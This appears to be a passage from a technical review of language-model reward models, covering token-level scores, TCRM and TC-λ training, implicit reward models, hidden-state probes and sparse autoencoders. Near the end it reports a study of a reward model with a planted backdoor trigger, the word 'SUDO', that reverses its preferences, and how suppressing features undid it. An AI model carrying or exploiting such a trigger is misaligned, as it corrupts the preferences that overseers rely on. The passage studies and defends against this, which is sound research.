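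Where reward models do detect errors more easily near the end of a response, this can be compatible with early differences because the studies use different kinds of pairs. Real preference pairs differ in many ways at once, and an opening may show that one response is rude or misunderstands the request. The two copies in a planted-error test share the same opening, so the model can't use those cues to tell them apart. A model could decide most real pairs by their openings and still detect an isolated error more easily near the end.

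Another explanation is that signs of quality may run through a whole response, so a model can learn them from any part, including the text closest to the token where it produces the score. Qi and colleagues' results don't contradict this. They removed the second half of each training response, so their models may have learned to rely on the end of the first half instead.

Training pairs may also differ early in the response but late in the input. In HH-RLHF, both members of a pair share the whole conversation and differ only in the final reply, according to *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). When that study kept only the first 384 tokens of each input, 8.1% of its 8,000 test pairs became identical, nearly all because the differing text had been cut. A model trained on such data could learn to rely on the last few hundred tokens of its input, which would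 cover all of a short reply but only the end of an 8,000-token answer.

This would help explain why a scalar model favours the end of a long response over its middle. But if the model used only a fixed number of final tokens, its accuracy should fall as responses get longer, because more errors would come before those tokens. Huang and colleagues found that length made little difference to accuracy. A gradual preference for later text fits their results better than a strict cutoff.

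### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Training one reward model on the first halves of responses and another on the last halves would test whether signs of quality are repeated throughout a response. Researchers would need to cut both responses in a pair to the same number of tokens, so that the models can't use length to predict which one was preferred. If the two models perform equally well, signs of quality appear throughout the response. If the model trained on last halves does much worse, the opening contains more information about quality.

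To measure what a trained model uses, researchers could exchange halves between the two responses in a pair. This produces four texts: the chosen response (CC), the rejected response (RR), the chosen opening with the rejected ending (CR), and the rejected opening with the chosen ending (RC). If r is the score, the effects of the opening and the ending are

opening = ½ [r(CC) + r(CR) − r(RC) − r(RR)]

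ending = ½ [r(CC) + r(RC) − r(CR) − r(RR)]

The two effects always add up to the original gap, r(CC) − r(RR). Suppose the chosen response scores 3.2, the rejected one 2.0, CR 2.3 and RC 1.9. The opening then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2-point gap and the ending for 0.4. The mixed texts may read awkwardly where the halves meet, but if this lowers both scores equally, the penalty cancels out. Dividing responses into thirds would allow the middle's effect to be measured separately.

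Adding harmless text after a planted error would test whether the model relies on the last few hundred tokens. If it does, the added text should weaken its response to an error that was previously near the end. If short training replies cause this late bias, repeating the test on models trained with longer replies should show the bias shrinking as the replies get longer.

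## Scores read before the response ends

A standard reward model reads its score at the last token, but researchers can apply the reward head to every other token as well:

r_k = w · h_k + b

Here h_k is the last layer's hidden state at token k of the response. One pass through the model gives a value at every token. Because attention is causal, the value at token 450 is the one the model would output if the text stopped there, with no end-of-sequence token. If these values were meaningful, a researcher could track the score through the answer about the medicine and see whether it falls at the wrong dose.

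### What ordinary reward models output before the end

In 2024, Huang and colleagues examined these values in the reward models they had trained to grade summaries. Before the last token, the values were almost always negative, regardless of the reward model or the chatbot that wrote the summary. In the summary that ends "leave me alone?", the first six values lie between −4.47 and −7.04, although the final score is 0.65. Since the reference summaries averaged zero, these values, taken literally, would mean that almost every opening is far worse than average.

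*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The loss has no term for partial responses, so two models that agree on every complete response could still disagree on every partial one. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) lists several training methods that nevertheless assume a reward model trained on complete responses can also give useful feedback on single tokens.

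Nikulkov found that values read halfway through a response are poor predictors of which response in a pair is preferred. He trained seven standard reward models, starting from six sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama 3.1, on 90% of a Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and tested them on the rest. At the final token, the models ranked 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs correctly. Middle-token accuracy, measured halfway through each response, was only 48.0% to 60.1%, and five of the seven models were within about two points of the 50% expected by chance.

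The two largest Qwen3 models both reached 60.1%, so their early values are not pure noise. Smaller differences mean little, because the standard Llama model's middle-token accuracy was 51.1% in the main results and 53.4% in a later experiment, with the same final accuracy of 92.6%.

### Why noise doesn't show that the information is missing

Training fits the reward head to the last token alone. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the first tracked quality at the last token while the second tracked it at token 450. A head with weights (1, 0) would work well at the last token but miss the evidence at token 450. A probe with its own weights for earlier tokens could detect it.

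Some studies do find a useful signal when ordinary reward models score openings. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, start many responses at once and abandon those whose openings score badly. In one example they generated 1,000 responses to a request for help with hacking into a bank account, and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. A response that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 and then 8.19, the highest final score of all. One that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every response whose opening scored lower than the refusal's would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the refusal.

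All of these responses answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't inflate the correlation, as they may have done in *InCo-DPO*. But the first sentence usually shows whether a chatbot is refusing, while a wrong dose in an otherwise sound answer is much harder to detect.

*TreeBoN* (2024) describes the scores of partial responses as "chaotic". Its examples, which use a different reward model, include a rise of 3.70 and a fall of 2.66 from one sentence to the next. Both findings can be true. The two openings in the hacking example differ by 4.8 points, so swings of two or three points within a response would make the ranking less reliable but not useless. Such swings are a serious problem for someone trying to find the effect of one sentence.

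The signal is weaker on ordinary chat replies. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often existing reward models scored the opening of the chosen response higher in pairs from HH-RLHF. The models did so for 57% of pairs after five tokens and 60% after 50. For a rough comparison, Nikulkov's standard model reached 72.2% on HH-RLHF with complete replies.

### Training every token to predict the final score

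Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the reward head at every token of the response. The target at token k is the average final score of all the ways the response could continue:

r_k = E[ r_K | prompt, response up to token k ]

K is the last token and E is the expected value. If three quarters of the possible continuations of an opening end with a score of 2 and one quarter end with −2, the right value at that point is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. TCRM uses the model's own final score as the target because nobody observes the ideal target, the true quality of the finished response.

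TCRM adds two terms to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first, lookahead consistency, penalises the gap between each early score and the final one:

L_LA = Σ (r_k − SG[r_K])², summed over every token before the last

Squared error leads to the right target because the single guess that minimises it is the average. If the outcomes 2, 2, 2 and −2 are equally likely, the best guess is 1. Training data rarely contain the same opening twice, so the model has to learn these averages from similar openings.

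The second term, smoothness, penalises the gap between neighbouring scores:

L_sm = Σ (r_{k−1} − SG[r_k])², summed over every pair of neighbouring tokens

At the second-to-last token, the reward model learns to predict its score at the last token. At the token before that, it learns to predict the second-to-last score, and so on back to the start. Nikulkov proves that if each step is solved in turn, starting from the end, every score again equals the expected final score. The term also reflects that most tokens add little information, so the score should usually change little from one token to the next.

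SG stands for stop-gradient. It holds the value in brackets fixed, so training closes a gap by moving only the earlier score towards the later one. Without it, the final score would also move towards scores based on only part of the response. In the smoothness term, the best value at each token would then be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so the scores would lag behind the text.

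The full loss is

L = L_BT + 0.1 · L_sm + 0.01 · L_LA

with both added terms computed for the chosen and the rejected response. TCRM needs no extra labels and no change to the model's architecture.

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt. Here the only reward comes at the last token, so the value at token k is the expected final score, which is also TCRM's target. The lookahead term matches the Monte Carlo method of training value functions, which compares each prediction with the actual outcome. The smoothness term matches temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one.

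PPO, a common algorithm for training chatbots with a reward model, normally trains a separate value model. Huang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model and noted that training turned it into something like a reward model for every token. Because TCRM provides such predictions from the start, Nikulkov used one frozen model as both the reward model and the value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A variant that used a lightly adapted copy as the value model produced a chatbot about as good as the conventional one, with an AI judge preferring its answers in 33.7% of comparisons and the conventional chatbot's in 34.3%.

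### Results by model size

The table gives Nikulkov's results as final-token accuracy followed by middle-token accuracy, in percent. It includes two other methods, TC-λ and implicit reward models, which he trained on the same data.

| Starting model | Standard | TCRM | TC-λ | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 84.2 / 63.5 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 78.2 / 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 75.3 |
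| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 89.7 / 78.1 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 83.3 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 83.4 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.9 | – | 82.6 / 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 84.7 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 84.4 / 79.8 |

TCRM left final accuracy almost unchanged and raised middle-token accuracy for every model. The highest middle-token accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 60.1% for the standard model of the same size. Llama improved the most, from 51.1% to 84.7%, and Qwen3 1.7B improved the least, by about five points. The jump between the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models may not be due entirely to size, because the two largest models were trained in smaller batches and so received more updates.

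These figures show that the first half of a response usually contains enough information to predict which response was preferred, consistent with Qi and colleagues' results from shortened training data. They don't show that the standard models' hidden states already contained the prediction, because TCRM retrained the whole network as well as the head. They also don't show that TCRM detects errors in the middle of a response, since tone or a misread question can indicate which response was preferred much earlier.

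Reading each response's score at its halfway point may also let length affect the result. A 600-token response is read at token 300, while a 300-token response is read at token 150. If scores tend to rise as a response goes on, the longer response has an advantage unrelated to the content of its first half. Comparing both responses at the same token position would avoid this.

The gains are smaller on other data. When Nikulkov trained and tested on the same dataset, middle-token accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.1% on HH-RLHF and from 52.6% to 76.1% on UltraFeedback. A model trained on the Skywork pairs reached only 58.0% middle-token accuracy on HH-RLHF, but its final accuracy there was also low, at 62.6%.

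Better early scores did little to help the strongest models recognise false statements. In the factuality category of RewardBench 2, TCRM with Qwen3 32B scored 73.7%, against 72.6% for the standard version. The scores were 60.0% against 59.8% with Llama, and 66.5% against 67.6% with Qwen3 14B. Among the smaller models, the differences ranged from a gain of eight points to a loss of seven.

### What each part of the loss contributes

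Nikulkov also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each added term alone. At the weights used in the full loss, smoothness gave a middle-token accuracy of 61.1% and lookahead gave 77.9%, compared with 84.7% for the two together. Larger weights helped only up to a point. Raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced final accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3%, and a weight of 1 reduced it to 72.8%. All tokens share the same network, so putting a large weight on the early scores can make the final score less accurate even with the stop-gradient in place.

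The evidence for the stop-gradient is unclear. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster without it, but the printed results show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, final accuracy is 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. At a weight of 1, it is 72.8% with and 83.8% without. The labels on the two sets of results may be swapped. At the weight TCRM uses, the stop-gradient makes almost no difference.

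### How accurate the predictions are

TCRM's early scores only approximate the expected final score. Nikulkov found that they start too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, and that both errors shrink as the response goes on. This pattern alone doesn't indicate a fault, because even a perfect predictor that had seen only the opening would underestimate the responses that later turned out well.

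A second test does show that the early scores are too cautious as predictions of the final score. If they were true expected values, the remaining change in the score would be uncorrelated with the current score. Instead the two are positively correlated, so responses with high early scores tend to finish even higher and those with low early scores even lower. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't use all the information in the text so far.

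The prediction error falls steadily but is still above zero just before the end, because the score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token. Until that token appears, the response could still add a mistake or supply a missing fact. So even in a model trained to predict its score throughout, part of the verdict forms only at the last token.

### Splitting a score into token increments

With a value at every token, the final score can be written as a sum of changes. The increment for token k is

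d_k = r_k − r_{k−1}

and if an empty response counts as zero, the increments add up exactly to the final score. This is true of any list of numbers, so it doesn't make the increments meaningful. In Huang and colleagues' summary, the last three increments are 2.10 for "alone", 2.07 for the question mark and 0.41 for the end-of-sequence token. Nobody would conclude that the question mark improved the summary by two points. Increments are worth interpreting only if training has made the early scores meaningful.

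Nikulkov illustrates the difference with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's scores jump around throughout. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

Suppose, for example, that the score is 2.0 after the 5, −1.0 after the 10 and −0.2 at the end. The 10 then has an increment of −3.0, and the tokens after it add 0.8 in total. After the 10, the response might have continued with 15 and 25, the sums that follow from the mistake. The 13 makes it likely that only one number is wrong, so the expected final score rises even though the mistake is as serious as when it appeared.

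In other examples, the score changes before the response states anything right or wrong. When the question is what the capital of Italy is, the answer "It is Rome" loses points on its first words, because the model scores the one-word answer higher, and gains them back at "Rome". "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" loses points when the extra phrase begins and recovers some when the phrase turns out to be true. In a short algebra problem, however, the score stays level over two correct steps and falls at the step that wrongly concludes that y = 2 from 2y = 2.

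Nikulkov chose these short responses as illustrations. His larger test, on maths solutions from ProcessBench, checks whether drops in the score locate the first wrong step. Nobody appears to have tested TCRM with errors planted at different positions in responses thousands of tokens long.

### Predicting the final score and grading the text so far

An early score of this kind predicts the quality of the finished response, so it can differ from a grade of the text written so far. If the score doesn't fall at the wrong dose, the model may have failed to detect the error. But it may also have already predicted a poor answer, or it may have learned from its training data that such mistakes are usually corrected a few sentences later.

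The prediction also depends on which chatbot writes the rest of the response. One chatbot may be more likely than another to correct the dose, so the same opening can have different expected scores. TCRM learns from the continuations in its training data, but according to Nikulkov, a frozen TCRM still worked as a value model in PPO while the chatbot was changing.

Other researchers give early scores different meanings. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the score of a step in a maths solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given everything up to that step. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives a partial response the score of its best possible continuation. The opening whose continuations end at 2 or −2 would therefore score 2, however unlikely the good ending is. Under this rule, an answer with a wrong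 dose could keep a high score as long as a full correction remained possible.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, also describe the score at each token as an estimate of the final reward. But they apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of all the token scores. That loss doesn't require each score to be a good prediction, because a high score at one token can make up for a low score at another.

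Xie and colleagues measured separately how well reward models grade the opening of a response and how well they predict which complete response people preferred. They asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human judges, which of two openings was better. Ordinary reward models agreed with those judgments more than 65% of the time at every length, but they predicted which complete response people had preferred only 57% to 60% of the time. The opening GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 preferred came from the response people had chosen in fewer than 45% of pairs after five tokens, and in fewer than 65% after 50. On these short replies, the ordinary models' scores were closer to a grade of the opening than to a prediction about the complete response.

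Training a model only to predict the final preference could teach it to reward an opening that reads badly but tends to lead to preferred responses. Xie and colleagues train on pairs of openings labeled with the final preference, and guard against this problem by discarding pairs where an existing reward model scores the rejected response's opening higher.

Even a good prediction can't replace the final score for judging whether an error matters. TCRM's score might fall by two points at token 450 and recover both by token 900, which would leave best-of-n selection unaffected. The drop would also be evidence only about TCRM, since a standard model trained on the same pairs could respond differently to the same sentence.

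### TC-λ

*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method for sorting texts into categories. The method is based on the fact that a well-calibrated prediction should equal the average of the predictions one token later. If an estimate would rise on average at the next token, it is too low now.

Their method, TC-λ, works backwards from the end of the text. The target at the last token is the true category, and each earlier target is a mixture:

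z_k = λ · z_{k+1} + (1 − λ) · p_{k+1}

Here p_{k+1} is the classifier's prediction one token later, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the training target at every token is the true category, as in the outcome reward models that Lambert describes. With λ = 0, the target at each token before the last is just p_{k+1}. At λ = 0.95, the targets come from an average of 19 tokens ahead.

A classifier trained only at the last token can miss much of the useful information in the first few tokens. On a collection of medical abstracts with 23 categories, such a classifier was right 16.7% of the time after four tokens, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common category. A classifier trained with TC-λ was right 33.7% of the time after four tokens. On complete abstracts, the two classifiers reached 80.6% and 81.8%.

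Maystre and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's solution to a school-level maths problem would be correct. After only eight tokens, it could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost 70% of the time. Eight tokens rarely contain a mistake, or even a calculation, so the model is predicting how the solution will turn out. The researchers used these predictions to reach a given accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens, by starting twice as many solutions as needed and dropping the less promising half after ten tokens.

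For preference data, Nikulkov kept the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token and applied the TC-λ targets to the scores. Setting λ = 0 then gives TCRM's smoothness term, and λ = 1 gives its lookahead term. TCRM adds these two terms, while TC-λ uses a single value of λ between 0 and 1. TCRM had higher middle-token accuracy at every model size where he tested both, but the gap was only 2.4 points for Qwen3 14B. He reports results for one value of λ, so a different value might have narrowed the gap for the other models.

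### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model has no reward head. Its score comes from the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to the words of a response. Developers usually create one through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score compares the trained chatbot π with the version before training, π_ref:

r = β · Σ ln [ π(token k | earlier text) / π_ref(token k | earlier text) ]

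The sum runs over all tokens in the response, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.05 and training has reduced the probability of the wrong dose at token 450 from 10% to 2%. That token contributes 0.05 × ln(0.2), or about −0.08. If training has raised the probability of the right dose from 10% to 30%, the right dose would contribute about +0.05.

In this design, the score for part of a response is the sum of the terms for its tokens. The term for token 450 counts as much as the term for token 899, and it doesn't have to pass through a chain of attention steps to affect the final score. A penalty in the middle therefore can't fade with distance, although hundreds of other terms can still outweigh it.

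In Nikulkov's comparison, implicit models had middle-token accuracies of 73.6% to 79.8%, the best of the four methods for the two smallest Qwen3 models and for Qwen3 8B. But their final accuracy was 5.7 to 10.9 points lower than the standard models'. Huang and colleagues had already found lower accuracy with DPO on summaries, at three model sizes with four random seeds each. They suspected that adjusting the probabilities of many tokens is harder than learning a single reward head.

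Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the weakness of implicit reward models to a reliance on particular words. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained standard and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When they reworded the responses without changing the meaning, the standard models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

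A model that had learned nothing would score 50%, so the implicit models had come to prefer the reworded disagreement. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. If only the reward head changes, one training step on a preference pair changes a standard model's score for a new response by

Δr = c · h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where c is a positive number and each h is the hidden state for a complete response. A new response gains if its hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, whatever words it uses. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two responses share the same tokens. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing takes probability away from other words that could have stood in its place, so a paraphrase can lose points.

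The difference also appears in ordinary preference data, though less sharply. Razin and colleagues trained six pairs of models on UltraFeedback. On new responses from the same dataset, standard models averaged 75.2% and implicit models 64.6%. On paraphrased or translated versions, the averages were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on maths and code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%.

This makes the term at token 450 in the answer about the medicine hard to interpret. A low value could mean that training has made the chatbot less likely to state a wrong dose, or only that it now favours a different phrasing, such as "half a gram" instead of "500 mg". Comparing several wordings of the right and wrong doses would help distinguish these explanations.

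Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they use hidden states from the middle of a response, before the full meaning is clear. They trained models with a reward head on the states of all the intermediate tokens, and found that using these states did not explain the gap. Training a reward head on earlier tokens therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, which fits TCRM's almost unchanged final accuracy.

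## Probes trained on hidden states

An ordinary reward model's early scores are mostly noise, but its hidden states at token 450 could still contain clear evidence of the wrong dose. Researchers can test this by freezing the model and training a probe on those states.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first needs labeled examples. Pairs like those in the needle test would do. The researcher runs each copy through the reward model, saves the hidden state at one chosen token after one chosen layer, and fits a logistic regression:

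P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + c))

Here h is the saved hidden state, v is a vector of learned weights and c is a constant. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a probe of this kind at the last token of ordinary language models' solutions to maths problems. It first rescales each number in h to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It also penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of its 100 training problems.

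Researchers usually report a probe's success as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen faulty example higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With paired examples, the probe can also learn from the difference between the two hidden states. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the rejected response's state from the chosen one's at every layer of ordinary language models. This removes much of what the two responses share, such as their topic.

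### A grid of positions and layers

Repeating the fit at many tokens and layers gives a grid of probe accuracies. For planted errors, it makes sense to count positions from the error:

- Before the error, the two copies are identical, and causal attention makes their hidden states identical too. Every probe there must perform at chance, and any other result means a bug.
- At the error, even the lowest layer may separate the copies, simply because the words differ.
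- The sentence after the error has the same words in both copies. A probe that succeeds there must be using information that attention has carried forward.
- At the readout token, the probe shows how much of that information remains where the model computes its score.

Each cell of the grid needs its own probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three ways of reading a text in three ordinary chat models. They used probes to predict whether TruthfulQA answers were true and whether Yelp reviews were positive. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to attract false answers. The table shows AUROC on held-out texts.

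| Task | Model | Last token | Highest-scoring token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

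For the "highest-scoring token" column, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the maximum score. They fitted no probe to individual tokens elsewhere in the text, so they warn that the drop shows how poorly a direction fitted at the last token transfers to other tokens, not that those tokens contain less information. Longer texts are also more likely to have a high maximum by chance, which may account for part of the drop.

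They fitted a new probe to the averaged states. Averaging reduced accuracy on truthfulness but not on sentiment, perhaps because sentiment runs through a whole review. A wrong dose is more like the truthfulness case. A five-token error in a 900-token answer makes up about half a percent of the average.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a clearer advantage for averaging. They asked Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, to describe the scene in a caption, and tested whether captions of similar images produced similar hidden states. The mean hidden state over 128 generated tokens reflected image similarity better than the hidden state of any single token. Mixing the first, middle and final thirds also worked better than using any one third, so the middle added something that the end lacked.

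But averaging over the prompt's tokens did not produce the same gain. A reward model reads a response written by another model, much as a chatbot reads its prompt, so it is unclear which result applies to reward models. The test also measured how well the states captured a text's general subject, which a single wrong number hardly changes.

Across layers, probe accuracy tends to form a broad plateau. In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged an ordinary Llama model's hidden states over each maths solution and classified the solution as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy at every layer. A plateau like this doesn't show at which layer a model's judgment forms.

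Probes can also be equally accurate at two layers that encode the information differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes could predict an ordinary model's preferences from as early as layer 2, but their directions agreed with each other only from about layer 26 onwards.

### Controls

When a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer training examples than that, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. Those examples must also come from prompts that weren't used in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) puts all the states from one question in the same data split, because states from the same chain of reasoning are very similar.

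Random labels can reveal memorisation. The researcher gives each inserted statement an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the statement appears, and trains a new probe on these labels. If the new probe does better than chance on held-out responses, it is recognising particular statements, and the original probe may have done the same.

Length can also make a probe look accurate. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on an ordinary model's last prompt token to predict whether the model's code will work. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after the study removed the part of the signal that length could explain linearly, so it was using more than length's linear effect.

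Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found features in an ordinary model that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning, but the features mostly captured the form of a completed solution. A probe for errors in the middle of a response could likewise detect whether the response is complete, rather than whether it contains an error, if the faulty responses also tended to stop early.

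Editing a text can leave traces unrelated to truth. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained probes on image captions and altered versions of them. The probes scored altered captions below their sources but couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 real captions. To check whether the probes were detecting the editing itself, the study also paired captions with edited versions that were still true. In these pairs, the smaller model's probe favored the source 51% of the time, close to chance, whereas a rule based on the text's probability favored it 91% of the time.

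Finally, some kinds of error should appear only in the test set. A probe trained on wrong doses and tested on other wrong doses might have learned only about numbers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports in its literature review that truthfulness probes transfer between similar tasks but fail on very different ones. Training a probe on doses and dates and testing it on false claims about side effects would show whether it detects falsehood more generally.

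### Information that the score doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), an ordinary language model had to pick out the right value among competing ones. On trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

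In a reward model, evidence of the wrong dose might be present at token 450 but not at any later token. It might also reach the last token in a direction orthogonal to the reward direction, where it has no effect on the score, or it might change the score too little to matter.

A probe's weights can look strongly related to the reward direction even when the error the probe detects doesn't affect the score, because a good probe also uses its weights to cancel noise. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is an error signal plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, with weights (1, −1). A reward head with weights (0, 1) outputs only the noise, so the error never affects the score. Yet the two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of −0.71.

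Sadeghi and Becker found a similar separation in practice. They steered their three models by adding various directions to the hidden states, and measured how the models' behaviour changed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and task, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference between the two groups' average states than the best probe was.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in an ordinary Llama model for deception and awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection, so the peak of a probe grid may be the wrong place to intervene.

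At the readout token, a probe can be compared more directly with the score, because the score is also a linear function of the last hidden state. A probe with the reward direction as its weights would rank every pair as the reward model does, so the best linear probe must do at least as well. If, among pairs with a mid-response error, the best probe ranked 95% correctly and the score only 70%, the last hidden state would contain a good deal of evidence about the error that the head does not use.

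### Probes of reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on frozen reward models to predict six qualities of a response, including correctness and harmlessness. The probes read only the end token after the last layer, so the results cover only what reaches that token. When each quality had two labels, the best 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 90.9% on harmlessness and 72.6% on correctness, compared with 80.4% and 69.4% for a baseline built on the same starting model. Its advantage was much smaller on correctness, the quality that matters most for detecting a wrong dose.

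Some of the published accuracies may only reflect how often the most common label occurs. Five models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would be very unlikely unless most of their probes gave the same answer to every example. Two unrelated models share the top score on correctness, 74.5%, and their probes may have reached it by labelling every response as correct. Reporting the share of the most common label beside each result would show whether this happened.

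Huo and colleagues also try to show which qualities a score relies on. They group responses by label, find the centre of each group's hidden states, and measure how far a new response's state is from each centre. They interpret a short distance as reliance on that quality. But distance depends on the whole hidden state, including the parts that the reward head ignores, and they didn't change the state to see whether the score moved.

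The distances did help identify unreliable scores. When Huo and colleagues dropped responses that were far from every centre during reinforcement learning, the resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for standard training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains probes of reward models on the labels of one preference dataset and tests them on two others. Probes of reward models trained with the study's own method did better than probes of those trained with the simplest method, by 4.9 points on one unseen dataset but only 0.9 on the other. These probes predict which response people preferred overall, so they can't isolate factual errors.

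### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

A probe is trained to detect a property that the researcher has already chosen to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features without labels and expresses each hidden state as a combination of only a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained sparse autoencoders on two small Llama reward models, three quarters of the way through their layers. Each had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at one token. To find features related to safety, the researchers read the last token of each sentence, added up each feature's activations over the text, and computed

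s = (A_chosen − A_rejected) / (A_chosen + A_rejected + C)

Here A is a feature's total activation over all the chosen or all the rejected responses. C is the average of A_chosen + A_rejected across features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features that differed most, and the researchers kept 32 that it rated highly relevant to safety.

Adding up the activations discards their positions. If the researchers had kept the value for each sentence, they could have seen whether a feature for dangerous advice becomes active at a harmful passage in the middle of a response. In their main test, they reversed the labels of the training pairs that the features marked as safest. New reward models trained on the altered data were much worse at judging safety. This shows that the features can identify influential training pairs, but not that the original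 model's scores depended on those features.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the effect on the score directly. It alters preference pairs without changing their substance until a reward model reverses its choice, then examines the model's features at layer 12. One of its four models had a planted trigger, the word "SUDO" in the prompt, that reverses its preferences. Suppressing the features that this trigger overactivated restored the right choice in 95.1% of the affected pairs from HH-RLHF, and the model still chose correctly in 95.6% of normal pairs. Suppression worked less well on paraphrases, restoring 29.5% of the choices for a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters.

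The study also trained classifiers to detect the altered pairs. For paraphrases scored by the Skywork model, the AUROC was 0.554 with raw hidden states and 0.988 with autoencoder features. The timing of the averaging may explain much of the gap. Both versions average over the response, but the autoencoder processes each token before the averaging, so a feature active at only a few tokens can still stand out. Averaging the raw states first can obscure the same signal. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewording, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the unaltered pairs contained no rewriting.

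*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself, so that researchers can trace each score to a small number of features. This narrows the gap between the information present in the hidden states and the information the score uses, but only for reward models built this way.

### Value probes in ordinary language models

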